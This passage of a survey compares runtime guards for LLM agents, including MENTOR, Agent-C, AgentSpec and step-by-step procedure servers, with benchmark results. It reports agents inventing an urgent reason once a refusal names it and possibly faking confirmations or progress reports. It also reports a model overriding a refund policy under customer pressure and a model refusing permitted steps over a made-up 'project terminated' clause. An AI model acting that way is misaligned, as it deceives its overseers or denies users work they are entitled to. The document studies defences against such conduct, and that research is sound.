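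This difference determines which rules a gate can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's actions and stopping the program when it is about to break the policy. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Suppose the travel agent has checked the distance but not yet booked. The monitor can't make it book, because the agent may never book if allowed to continue and certainly won't if stopped.

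*Edit automata* (Ligatti and colleagues, 2005) studies more powerful monitors. An edit automaton can stop a program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. This lets it enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. For an agent, inserting an action means the harness makes the call itself. That suits a step like archiving a scan report after installing software, because the harness already knows which report to archive. It suits the booking less well, because someone still has to choose the train or flight.

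A harness can also refuse to let the agent finish. If the agent ends its job by calling `done`, then "no `done` before a successful booking" is a safety rule that a gate can enforce. But refusal alone doesn't guarantee a booking, because the agent may repeat a blocked call until it reaches the harness's step limit and the job ends with no trip booked. To make progress, the agent has to find a permitted next step by itself or the harness has to suggest one.

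### From a manual to a map of permitted calls

MENTOR can block calls and suggest the next call to make. A developer prepares it once for each manual, and it then handles every job under that manual.

In the first stage, Claude Opus 5 acts as translator, evaluator and orchestrator to turn the manual into rules. The translator writes the rules, while the evaluator invents test runs from the manual and labels each one compliant or not. An ordinary program then checks whether the rules classify the runs the same way. When a rule and a label disagree, the translator either revises the rule or contests the label, and the orchestrator resolves any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

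Next, software turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and each position in the game records what the rules still require. The software marks some calls at each position as unsafe and others as progressing, meaning that they help to fulfil an open obligation. For the three travel rules, the map contains these positions:

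| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing call |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
| Distance under 500 km | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| Distance 500 km or more | `done` | A booking, such as `book_flight` |
| Booking confirmed | | `done` |

A call can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule yet. Suppose the shop must email a confirmation to every customer it refunds, but forbids emails once a case is closed. If the agent pays the refund and closes the case before sending the email, it has broken neither rule yet, but it can no longer comply with both. A gate that blocks only immediate violations would let the agent close the case. The game looks ahead, so it rules out such dead ends. The agent can still make any safe call, even one that doesn't help.

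Temporal rules with simple true-or-false conditions don't cover the arguments of a call, such as the class of a ticket. MENTOR therefore has a separate set of conditions for arguments. In the example, business class requires both an urgent reason and the absence of an economy seat:

class = business → (urgent reason ∧ no economy seat)

A solver checks the condition, and if the call fails, it searches for values that would pass. In the Chicago example, it finds the same flight in economy. In SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks, an unguarded Qwen3 registered a patient with details that didn't match its own lookups in 68% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes, compared with 0% with MENTOR's text-based guard.

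The manual's rules are now formal, but the employee's request and some tool results are still in plain English, so a second language model, the labeler, converts them. Before the first call, it turns the request into a record of the two cities, the class and whether the employee gave an urgent reason. Later it sorts free-text results into fixed categories, such as "500 km or more". Every decision after that is deterministic but depends on the labeler reading the text correctly.

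### Advice as text, or masked tokens

One of MENTOR's two ways to influence the agent is the prompt shield, which works through text. When the shield blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and an exact call to make instead. When it allows a call but the agent still has open obligations, it adds a reminder to the result. It also rejects `done` while obligations are open, up to a limit. On the MANTRA tasks, it lets the agent stop after 25 calls even if the work is unfinished.

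The token shield acts while the model is writing the call. A language model generates text one token at a time and draws each token from a set of probabilities. The shield changes those probabilities, then rescales them to add up to one:

```
new p(t) = 0               if t can only lead to an unsafe call
           p(t) + 0.5 × b  if t continues a progressing call
           p(t)            otherwise
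```

The number b starts at 1 and rises each time the agent does not choose the call that makes progress, so the push grows stronger. Because tool names such as `book_flight` and `book_train` can begin with the same tokens, the shield blocks a token in a tool name only when every name that could still result is unsafe. The shield checks each argument separately, so the model can still write a forbidden combination. The harness therefore checks the finished call again before running it.

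The two methods led to different results in a clinic task where the agent must treat a patient with low magnesium. The manual requires it to check which foods are in stock before giving the patient one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, tried to give the patient milk without checking the stock. The prompt shield blocked the call and named the stock check as the next step, but the model made other calls and then repeated the blocked one, and the patient got nothing. With the token shield, the model couldn't write the forbidden call, and it checked the stock, found cheese and treated the patient.

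A developer must adapt the token shield to each model's format for tool calls. The shield also needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide in full, so developers using most commercial models have to work with the model's text instead.

### How much MENTOR helps

*MENTOR* tested two commercial models on four groups of MANTRA tasks, with and without the prompt shield. Operations covers office requests such as installing software, and Sneaky Sasquatch includes the clinic task. Each model attempted every task five times, and the figures below are pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded:

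| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

All eight figures improved, but each has a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's gain on the retail tasks could easily be due to chance. Even with the shield, both models failed at least once on most retail tasks.

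Part of the gain comes from consistency. On the airline tasks, Haiku succeeded in 67% of single runs both with and without the shield, but with the shield it passed all five runs on more tasks. In five of the eight comparisons, the share of tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in five runs fell with the shield. A mistranslated rule could cause this by blocking the correct call in every run, while a model without the shield might succeed by chance in one of them. The drops are small and may be noise.

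The shields helped weaker models more. On AgentOrca's bank tasks, the prompt shield raised Llama 3.1's score from 0% to 76% and the much stronger Qwen3.6's from 82% to 90%. On MANTRA, where Llama often did not follow written advice, the token shield raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

MENTOR controls only tool calls and, according to its paper, is unsuitable for jobs that require talking to people. The retail and airline tasks are adapted from τ²-bench so that the agent works from a written request. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would handle a conversation with the owner of the coffee machine, who might change her mind or have to consent to something halfway through.

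### Guards that block without helping

*MENTOR* also compared its method with three other guards, including Progent, which fits permissions to the task, and DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge an agent's behaviour against a written policy.

The third, AgentSpec, is a language for writing rules by hand. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give the example of a bank transfer:

```
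rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to transfer money, the software runs `is_to_family_member`, a function the developer wrote. If the recipient isn't family, the user must confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, have the model re-examine its plan, or run a predefined action, which Ligatti and colleagues call an insertion. The checks take milliseconds. Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code.

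Averaged over four open-weight models, these percentages of single runs passed MANTRA's checks:

| Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, text | MENTOR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 56% | 65% | 58% | 36% | 76% | 69% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Retail | 31% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
| Airline | 45% | 51% | 46% | 36% | 65% | 63% |

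DynaGuard did worse than no guard in all four groups, and AgentSpec and Progent did slightly worse on Sneaky Sasquatch. MENTOR had the best averages, but with Qwen3.6 on the Operations tasks, its prompt shield reached 79% while AgentSpec reached 84%. MENTOR's translation loop also produced the AgentSpec rules, so the table doesn't show how well AgentSpec could do with rules an expert wrote by hand.

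The most common failure under the other guards was stalling. On one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row by the model Gemma 4, including harmless lookups. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, which the manual requires only for certain actions. DynaGuard's judge receives only the calls that ran, not the ones it blocked, so it can't detect that the agent is repeating itself. AgentSpec's rules blocked the forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

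Progent's policy-writing model rarely unlocked a tool as a job proceeded. Across all the Operations runs, a call that had been blocked was later allowed only once.

An agent can also learn from a refusal how to get around a rule. Without a guard, the booking tool rejected the business-class request with a message saying that an urgent business reason was required, and agents often invented one. A refund gate that returns "supervisor approval missing" is safe only because the agent can't create the approval itself. If the missing item is an argument that the model fills in, the model may enter something false once the refusal names it. MENTOR avoids this by taking the urgent reason only from the employee's original request and by suggesting an economy ticket.

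### Agent-C and its guarantee

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that their system, Agent-C, never lets a forbidden call through. Its rules use words such as Before and After. One rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if an earlier lookup by email returned the customer who owns it. Rules can also read the shop's database through functions that the tools' developers supply.

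Each time the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the job and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it discards the call. With an open-weight model, it can rewind to the start of the call and have the model write a different one. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again, which uses more tokens. In tests with Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the model wrote an average of 359 tokens per turn with rewinding and 600 with re-prompting. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error instead of running a call.

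Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a call that Agent-C accepts, it still satisfies them afterwards. They also prove that every job that ends normally has satisfied all the rules, including those that require a later step. If the model tries to stop while a required call is outstanding, Agent-C ends the job with an error status, which the second theorem excludes. The proof therefore covers what the agent must not do but doesn't guarantee that the job gets finished, which is consistent with Schneider's result.

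Agent-C's rules can't require a future call to succeed either, because they can't refer to results that don't exist yet. A developer could require the travel agent to call the booking tool but couldn't write MENTOR's third rule, which requires a confirmed booking.

The proof assumes that the rules express the policy correctly, that the database functions return accurate data, and that no other process changes the data while the agent works. The last assumption is unrealistic for a shop where human staff edit the same orders.

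In the test setup, some actions need the customer's confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` to record it. Because the agent calls this tool itself, it could presumably record a confirmation that the customer never gave, and the gate would accept it.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

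| | Retail, complied | Retail, completed | Airline, complied | Airline, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 alone | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

A working gate produces 100% compliance by design, at least if the scorer applies the same rules as the gate. The completion rates are more informative. They rose by two to five points, so enforcement didn't reduce the number of completed tasks here, but more than half of the airline tasks still failed. Many of the violations that Agent-C prevented were evidently in tasks that would have failed anyway. The smaller Qwen3-32B improved much more, completing 53% of retail tasks instead of 26%. The extra checking made its ordinary tasks take 44% longer on average (480 seconds instead of 333).

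Agent-C helped most clearly when users tried to get something the policy forbids. On 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C, while none of the requests succeeded with it. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card wanted her refund sent to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Without Agent-C, the model tried to send it there, even though its prompt prohibited this.

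No direct comparison of Agent-C and MENTOR exists. *MENTOR* left Agent-C out because, according to the paper, its code hadn't been released.

### When the translation is wrong

A proof like Agent-C's concerns the rules as written, so it can't reveal a mistake in writing them. In Kamath and colleagues' example, a shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their rule tests whether the payment method is the original one or contains the text "gift_card". As printed, it doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool may.

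Mistakes can be hard to see even in a short formula. "Never pay a refund before a supervisor has approved it" looks like a direct match for

¬pay W approve

But once the supervisor has approved, this formula allows any number of payments. Test runs reveal the gap only if one of them contains a second payment:

| Test run | Policy | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, pay | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay | Forbidden | Forbidden |
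| Pay, approve | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Approve, pay, pay | Forbidden | Allowed |

A translation loop that tried only the first three runs would find complete agreement and stop, even though it still needs a second rule against paying again after a payment. MENTOR's loop can miss errors this way, and the paper says that agreement doesn't prove the rules correct. The same model also writes the rules and labels the test runs, so one misreading could affect both, as with MANTRA's checks.

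Kamath and colleagues warn that chaining Before rules can also forbid too much. Suppose a developer wants an eligibility check, then an approval, then a payment, and writes "approval before payment" and "eligibility check before approval". The second rule applies to every approval, including one for a goodwill voucher that needs no eligibility check.

*MENTOR* measured how the quality of the translation affects the agent's success. On the Operations tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and on 34% when either a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8 wrote them. On the retail tasks, the choice of translator mattered less, and the Sonnet model's rules did slightly better than Opus 5's.

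The labeler can do even more damage, because a correct set of rules is harmful if the software mislabels the facts it applies them to. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. With any of five open-weight models that hadn't been trained for the job, it passed 2% to 7%, far below its rate with no guard. With a small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it passed 68%.

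Other attempts at automatic translation have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the results were identical to those with hand-written rules. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one small model.

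Before the agent starts, and without any test runs, a solver can detect when two rules contradict each other, so that no sequence of calls satisfies both. It can't detect rules that are consistent but wrong, so someone who knows the procedure still has to read the rules. MENTOR makes that easier by storing each rule with the sentence of the manual it came from. When the shield refuses a valid call, its message quotes that sentence, so a reviewer can see which rule to correct.

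## What changes when the same task state is shown, directed or enforced?

Comparisons of guards, including the one in *MENTOR*, usually test whole systems against each other. The systems differ in their rules, the text they show the model and whether they refuse calls, so any of these differences could explain a better score. Zhang, Kweon and Han kept the task, model and rules the same and varied only how strongly they applied the record of progress to the agent, using a transcript, checklist, directive or gate.

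### A project with traps

In each episode, the agent runs a purchasing project for a user. Its prompt gives a plan of 5 to 18 steps and the prerequisites of each. Steps include signing a service agreement and placing the main equipment order. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order. Midway, the user cancels one step and removes a prerequisite from another.

Six of the user's messages test whether the agent has kept track:

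- Two ask for a step whose prerequisites are incomplete.
- Two ask again for a step that the agent has already finished.
- One asks about the cancelled step.
- One explicitly orders a finished step again and gives a reason.

Only the last of these should lead to any work. If the agent correctly puts off a step, the user asks for it again once its prerequisites are complete.

Every request has a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line that combines this number with the step's completion code, which appears only in the plan. This line is the receipt. The code identifies the step, and the number shows that the agent isn't repeating an old line. A program, not a language model, scores the line by exact match.

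An episode counts as a strict success only if the agent carries out every required step exactly once, repeats a step when the user orders it to, and does nothing that the plan or the user ruled out. A single mistake in 44 turns makes the episode a failure.

The checklist is an accurate list of steps that software updates from valid receipts and when the user changes the plan. The directive and the gate instead depend on a state machine, which also advances only on valid receipts. The agent's own model builds the state machine from the plan at the start and revises it when the user changes the plan. The directive and the gate also need a matcher, a separate call to the same model to identify which step each message is about. The gate includes the directive and adds refusals.

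### The main result

Zhang and colleagues ran 128 episodes for each figure below. The models answered without reasoning first, and the 15-step plan also had denser prerequisites.

| Strict success | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% | 25% | 32% |
| Checklist | 55% | 59% | 32% | 36% |
| Directive | 84% | 87% | 68% | 75% |
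| Gate | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The order is the same in every column, but the checklist's gain over the transcript is statistically clear only in the first. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the purchasing project with a software release, Qwen3-235B scored 48%, 44%, 78% and 93%, so the checklist didn't help there. Both projects come from the same generator and have a scripted, cooperative user, so the second tests new vocabulary more than new kinds of work.

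The gate's 98% is weak evidence of how good the model behind it is. Zhang and colleagues wrote a trivial agent that has no memory, ignores the plan and books whatever the user asks for. It scored 99% behind the gate, because the gate blocked nearly every action the agent shouldn't take.

The size of the gate's advantage also depends on a scoring rule. A model sometimes declines a step but quotes a booking line in its refusal, as in "this step was cancelled, no action taken", followed by the code and number. The main scoring counts that as carrying out the step. A second scoring counts it as a refusal, with these results for Qwen3-235B on the 10-step plan:

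| Arrangement | Main scoring | Quoted lines in refusals forgiven |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Checklist | 55% | 79% |
| Ledger that the agent writes itself | 70% | 81% |
| Directive | 84% | 90% |
| Gate | 98% | 98% |

Under the more forgiving scoring rule, the gate's lead over the directive is no longer statistically significant for this model at any plan length, and the largest gain comes from showing the checklist. The smaller model's directive score on the 15-step plan rises only from 75% to 77%, so it needs a gate under either rule. Neither rule is clearly right, since a real booking system might or might not act on a line quoted inside a refusal.

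### Repeating a finished step

When the agent had only a transcript, its most common failure was repeating a finished step. Suppose it has already placed the main equipment order, and its checklist marks that step as done. The user then writes, "Please place the main equipment order", with a new work-order number. The agent should confirm that the order exists and not place another. Instead, it looks up the step's prerequisites, finds them complete and orders the equipment again.

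When an agent repeats a finished step, it has checked whether the step is allowed but not whether it is still needed. Zhang and colleagues examined 52 such repeats by Qwen3-235B when it had only the transcript. In 42 of them, the reply never mentioned that the step was already finished.

To find out what would have prevented the repeats, they went back to 248 of these moments, left the earlier conversation as it was and changed one thing at a time:

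| Change at the moment of the repeated request | Share of replies that repeat the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Accurate checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Same checklist in the system prompt | 21% |
| "Already done, do not redo" added to the user's message | 1% |
| Same directive in the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's earlier booking line rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply deleted | 79% |

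The last two rows suggest that the model relies on its own booking line to determine what it has done. An accurate statement from another source has less effect unless it also specifies what to do.

Qwen3.6-35B repeated the step in 47% of replies, and the checklist made no difference. But in more than half of those repeats, the booking line followed a correct statement that the step was done. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model real tools, it repeated finished steps only 2% of the time, so its poor scores in the main experiment partly reflect the format.

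### The ledger the agent writes itself

In another arrangement, the agent kept its own ledger of finished and open steps, and no software verified it. The agent did better with this ledger than with the accurate checklist, scoring 70% against 55% on the 10-step plan and 79% against 59% on the 15-step plan.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model follows the task state more closely when it writes the state down than when it reads it. Their tests of memory systems are consistent with this. One system searched the conversation for similar past exchanges and added them word for word to the full transcript, which raised strict success on the 10-step plan from 38% to 67%. Mem0, a commercial-style memory tool that restates past events in its own prose, reached only 43%. When either system replaced the transcript instead of adding to it, agents completed at most 2 of 128 episodes.

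However, most of the ledger's advantage disappears when the scoring doesn't count quoted lines as errors (81% against 79%). The ledger may only have made the model less likely to quote a booking line while refusing. The ledger also didn't stop the agent from repeating steps. On the 10-step plan, 24 of the 26 repeats made in direct reply to a request came when the agent's own ledger already listed the step as done.

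The ledger also used more prompt tokens, about 326,000 per episode on the 15-step plan, compared with 215,000 for the checklist and 108,000 for the directive. The directive and the gate used fewer tokens than the bare transcript because the agent's replies were shorter and every later prompt repeats them. The matcher's extra calls offset part of that reduction, or possibly all of it on the 10-step plan.

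### Reasoning, and one sentence in the plan

The differences shrink when the model reasons before each turn. The DeepSeek V4 Pro columns come from an earlier version of the experiment, with a 15-step plan and only 32 episodes per figure:

| Strict success | Qwen3-235B reasoning, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B reasoning, 15 steps | DeepSeek, no reasoning | DeepSeek, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 80% | 63% | 69% | 38% |
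| Checklist | 80% | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| Directive | 88% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Gate | 95% | 93% | 97% | 97% |

For Qwen3-235B with reasoning, the gate and the directive are statistically indistinguishable. The agent attempts few steps that the gate would refuse, and nearly all the failures that remain under the gate are steps the agent didn't do. Some of these omissions came from the reasoning itself. In nine cases, the model declined a permitted step by citing a made-up "project terminated" clause.

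DeepSeek's 38% is out of line with the other reasoning results, and the plan's wording explains much of the difference. The plan did not originally say that each step should happen only once, so an agent could reasonably treat a second request as a new order. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence saying so and reran the transcript arrangement. With reasoning, DeepSeek then succeeded in all 32 episodes, compared with 16 of the same episodes without the sentence, so a gate could not have raised its success rate any further.

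Without reasoning, the sentence raised DeepSeek's successes only from 4 to 11. With the old plan, DeepSeek had scored 22 of 32 when the traps fell on other steps. Moving the traps cut that score to 4, so it isn't a stable estimate, and the DeepSeek results show at most that a strong model can do well without enforcement. No full comparison of the four arrangements exists for DeepSeek with the clearer plan.

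### When the model ignores the directive

A directive works only if the model follows it. On the 15-step plan, without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the directives that told it not to act, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and DeepSeek followed all 180. Each episode contains five or six of these directives, so Qwen3-235B followed every one in only 83% of episodes.

Whether a model follows the directive also depends on where the directive appears. Zhang and colleagues normally attach it to the user's latest message. When they moved it to the system prompt, Qwen3-235B's success on the 10-step plan fell from 84% to 39% with the directive alone, and from 98% to 66% with the gate. Qwen3.6-35B's success on the 15-step plan with the gate fell from 97% to 26%.

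This qualifies their claim that enforcement doesn't need obedience. The gate can stop a forbidden step whatever the model does, but an episode succeeds only if the agent also carries out the permitted steps, and blocking other steps can't make it do that. The 98% therefore depends on both the gate and a well-placed directive.

### When the record is wrong

A gate that refuses the wrong things can do more harm than no gate. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the state machine at random during 15-step episodes. They marked unfinished steps as done, finished steps as unfinished, and deleted prerequisites. Success with the gate fell as the errors increased:

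| Average errors per episode | Strict success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

Wrongly marking a step as done was the worst error. The agent failed all 12 episodes where this was the only error, but none of the 16 where the only error was one deleted prerequisite. Most of the damage came from the agent skipping steps that the software had wrongly reported as done, not from refusals. At the lowest error rate, rebuilding the list of finished steps from the receipts would have corrected all 43 affected decisions, so a harness can guard against these errors by recalculating its state from the log instead of relying on a stored copy.

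Even without deliberate corruption, the agent's model made mistakes when it turned the plan into a state machine. Across 1,280 episodes with the gate, Qwen3-235B failed to carry out a permitted step 68 times:

- 35 were over-blocks, in which the machine wrongly listed the step as blocked.
- 17 were cases in which the agent declined a step that the directive told it to do.
- 16 were bookings with a wrong code or work-order number.

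The over-blocks occurred because the machine lacked a completion code for a prerequisite, still required the cancelled step, or contained steps that waited for each other. A short program that checks for these defects without knowing the right answers flagged every episode that had an over-block. Zhang and colleagues calculate that using only directives in the flagged episodes would have avoided all refusals of correct bookings and left overall success about the same.

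### When users phrase things differently

In the main experiment, requests used the generator's standard wording, and the matcher almost always identified the right step. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues had another model reword every request, then reran 64 episodes on the 15-step plan:

| Strict success | Standard wording | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
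| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% |
| Gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher still matched about 97.6% of messages correctly. Nearly all its mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it matched to a neighbouring equipment step. It then reported to the agent that the requested step was blocked or already done, and the agent left that step out. An agent that had only the transcript interpreted the same phrase correctly.

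So the directive did no better than the checklist once users departed from the expected wording. The gate still did better, but a 22-point drop from a single misunderstood phrase suggests that its lead could disappear with real users, who vary their wording far more. This matcher had no option to ask the user for clarification when a match was uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues added messages that could refer to either of two permitted steps, the agent booked one without asking in 32 of 111 cases with the gate and 31 with the transcript.

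Delayed notice of the gate's refusals could also mislead the user. When Qwen3.6-35B received the notice on the next turn, 70 of its 86 refused bookings looked finished to the user, compared with none of 89 when the notice came in the same turn. Success was about the same either way.

### Real tools

Writing a line of text poorly simulates ordering equipment, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the purchasing project in LangGraph, giving each step a tool that writes the work-order number to a file. They ran 50 episodes per arrangement on a 10-step plan.

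Qwen3-235B scored 34%, 62%, 96% and 98%, almost the same pattern as before. But the gate never refused a call, so the directive had already led the model to make only calls the gate allowed. Qwen3.6-35B scored 52%, 58%, 88% and 88%.

When the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, the smaller model ran the prerequisites itself and then the step. The gate allowed each call at the time, but running the prerequisites was wrong because the user hadn't asked for them. A stricter gate that also refused any step other than the one requested raised the score to 96%. With 50 episodes, that gain could be chance, but the unrequested and premature steps disappeared.

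### Airline customers

The airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues didn't build, test the same idea. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state and tell the customer the essential information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). The airline's policy restricts cancellations, but the booking tools don't check those restrictions.

Qwen3-235B turned the policy into 16 rules, which software checked against the database before each change. In one arrangement, the software only showed the agent which rules applied. In another, it returned a forbidden call once with the reason, but ran it if the agent repeated it. In the third, it refused every time. All the prompts contained the policy, and each arrangement covered 50 tasks twice:

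| Qwen3-235B | Runs passed | Tasks passed both times | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26% | 26 |
| Applicable rules shown | 52% | 40% | 4 |
| Refused once, then allowed | 49% | 34% | 8 |
| Always refused | 54% | 44% | 0 |

The gate's 15-point gain over the prompt alone is statistically significant (95% interval 4 to 26 points), but its lead over the other two arrangements is not. Most of the improvement in completed tasks may have come from code working out how the policy applied to the booking, rather than from the refusals. The refusals clearly ensured that no rule-breaking change got through. In the arrangement that allowed a second attempt, the agent sometimes gave in to the customer. It overrode one notice because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation, and described this as "a goodwill gesture".

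With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, the gate had no measurable effect. The model passed 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it, while the share of tasks passed four times out of four went from 56% to 52%. Only 7 of the 200 runs without the gate contained a change that the rules could have caught. The model's errors were mostly wrong flights, payment details or passenger data in calls that the policy allowed, which a gate can't detect from the database.

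Model size doesn't predict which case applies, since the larger model here broke the rules far more often. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain on the same airline tasks for the older gpt-4o-mini, which probably also had much to correct. Gates raised its score from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the improvement held up on a second set of runs.

The rules blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's correct solutions, but this was partly luck. When Zhang and colleagues had a model translate the policy again with an earlier version of the rule vocabulary, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49. The benchmark supplied correct solutions to test the rules against, which a real airline would have to write for itself.

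### Tasks that depend on noticing something

Enforcement hurt performance on *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), where the hard part is recognising when to act. The benchmark simulates a week of everyday life in 80 steps. The agent has to remember intentions, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment once a slot opens, and select each one at the right moment. Some cues appear in the story, but others are on a clock or in channels such as email that the agent must decide to check.

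The score, F1, penalises both missed and mistaken actions:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + mistaken + missed)

Zhang and colleagues had the model build a record of the intentions and a matcher judge which were due. They tested two gates. One refused any action that the matcher hadn't judged to be due, and the other refused only actions that the record listed as finished or cancelled. Each score is the average of four runs of the same week:

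| F1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ledger that the agent writes itself | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate on recorded state only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

With Qwen3.6-35B, the first gate mostly blocked correct work because its matcher recognised only 37% of the intentions that were due. It refused about 22 actions per run, and 17 of them were due. The larger model's matcher was more accurate, but 28% of its announcements were wrong, and the agent usually acted on them. The checklist did best because it reminded the agent of the condition for each intention and let it decide. With Qwen3-235B, the checklist cut false alarms from about eight per run to one.

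It also beat the agent's own ledger here, which is the opposite of the purchasing result. An agent that keeps its own notes over a simulated week can miss a changed appointment, which the software's record is more likely to include. But the same week was run four times, which measures how much the model varies and can't show whether the approaches would rank the same in a different week.

Liu and Gabriel likewise found that no single aid worked best for all eight of their models. Having the models write their own to-do lists raised the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.79 to 0.75. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes increased mistaken actions across the eight models from 199 to 489.

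None of these methods reliably made agents check the hidden channels. In Liu and Gabriel's tests, the best arrangement caught fewer than 17% of the intentions that depended on a channel other than the clock. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with the checklist, Qwen3-235B missed all 15. A refund agent has the same problem if the supervisor's approval arrives by email. A gate will hold the payment until the approval arrives, but the customer gets her money only if the agent opens the inbox.

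## Do gates and step-by-step delivery improve work on business procedures?

A gate can only block the action that follows a skipped step, whereas step-by-step delivery is meant to prevent the skip. The agent gets one instruction at a time and receives the next only after it has carried out the current one and reported the result.

### One instruction at a time

Hans Schabert of AWS and Christoph Peters of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich tested this method in *One Step at a Time*. In their design, a server holds the procedure, and the agent reads it through a tool called `run_sop`. For the coffee machine refund, the exchange might go like this:

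1. The agent calls `run_sop` and receives the first instruction, to verify the customer's identity.
2. It calls the identity tool and gets a match.
3. It sends the server a short record of what it did and found.
4. The server returns the second instruction, to check the order.

This prevents the agent from reading the payment instruction until it has reported on the approval. But the server moves to the next step when a report arrives, and Schabert and Peters describe no check that the report is true. An agent that wrote "approved" without asking the supervisor would still receive the payment instruction. The server also withholds only instructions, so the agent could presumably call the payment tool before reaching that step. StateGate also reveals a job one stage at a time, but it checks the agent's files and limits its tools at each stage.

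The software package *sop-mcp* delivers procedures one step at a time, which "forces actual execution", according to its description. That claim is too strong for any server that relies on the agent's own report.

### Four models on SOP-Bench

Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials on 13 of SOP-Bench's business domains. Every agent worked from the same rewritten procedures, which named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and used words such as MUST and MAY to separate requirements from options. The agents either had the whole procedure in their prompt or received it from a server one step at a time.

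They counted a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for the task, and a correct answer as a grounded success only if it came from such a run. Other correct answers are ungrounded. The figures below cover 12 domains, because this measure didn't work for video annotation. Arrows run from the whole procedure in the prompt to step-by-step delivery:

| | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
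|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent runs | 76% → 95% | 86% → 97% | 92% → 99% | 95% → 99% |
| Grounded success | 61.0% → 67.5% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |
| Change in all correct answers | +2.3 points | −2.5 points | −4.7 points | −3.8 points |
| Cost per run | $0.004 → $0.010 | $0.023 → $0.058 | $0.021 → $0.045 | $0.021 → $0.044 |

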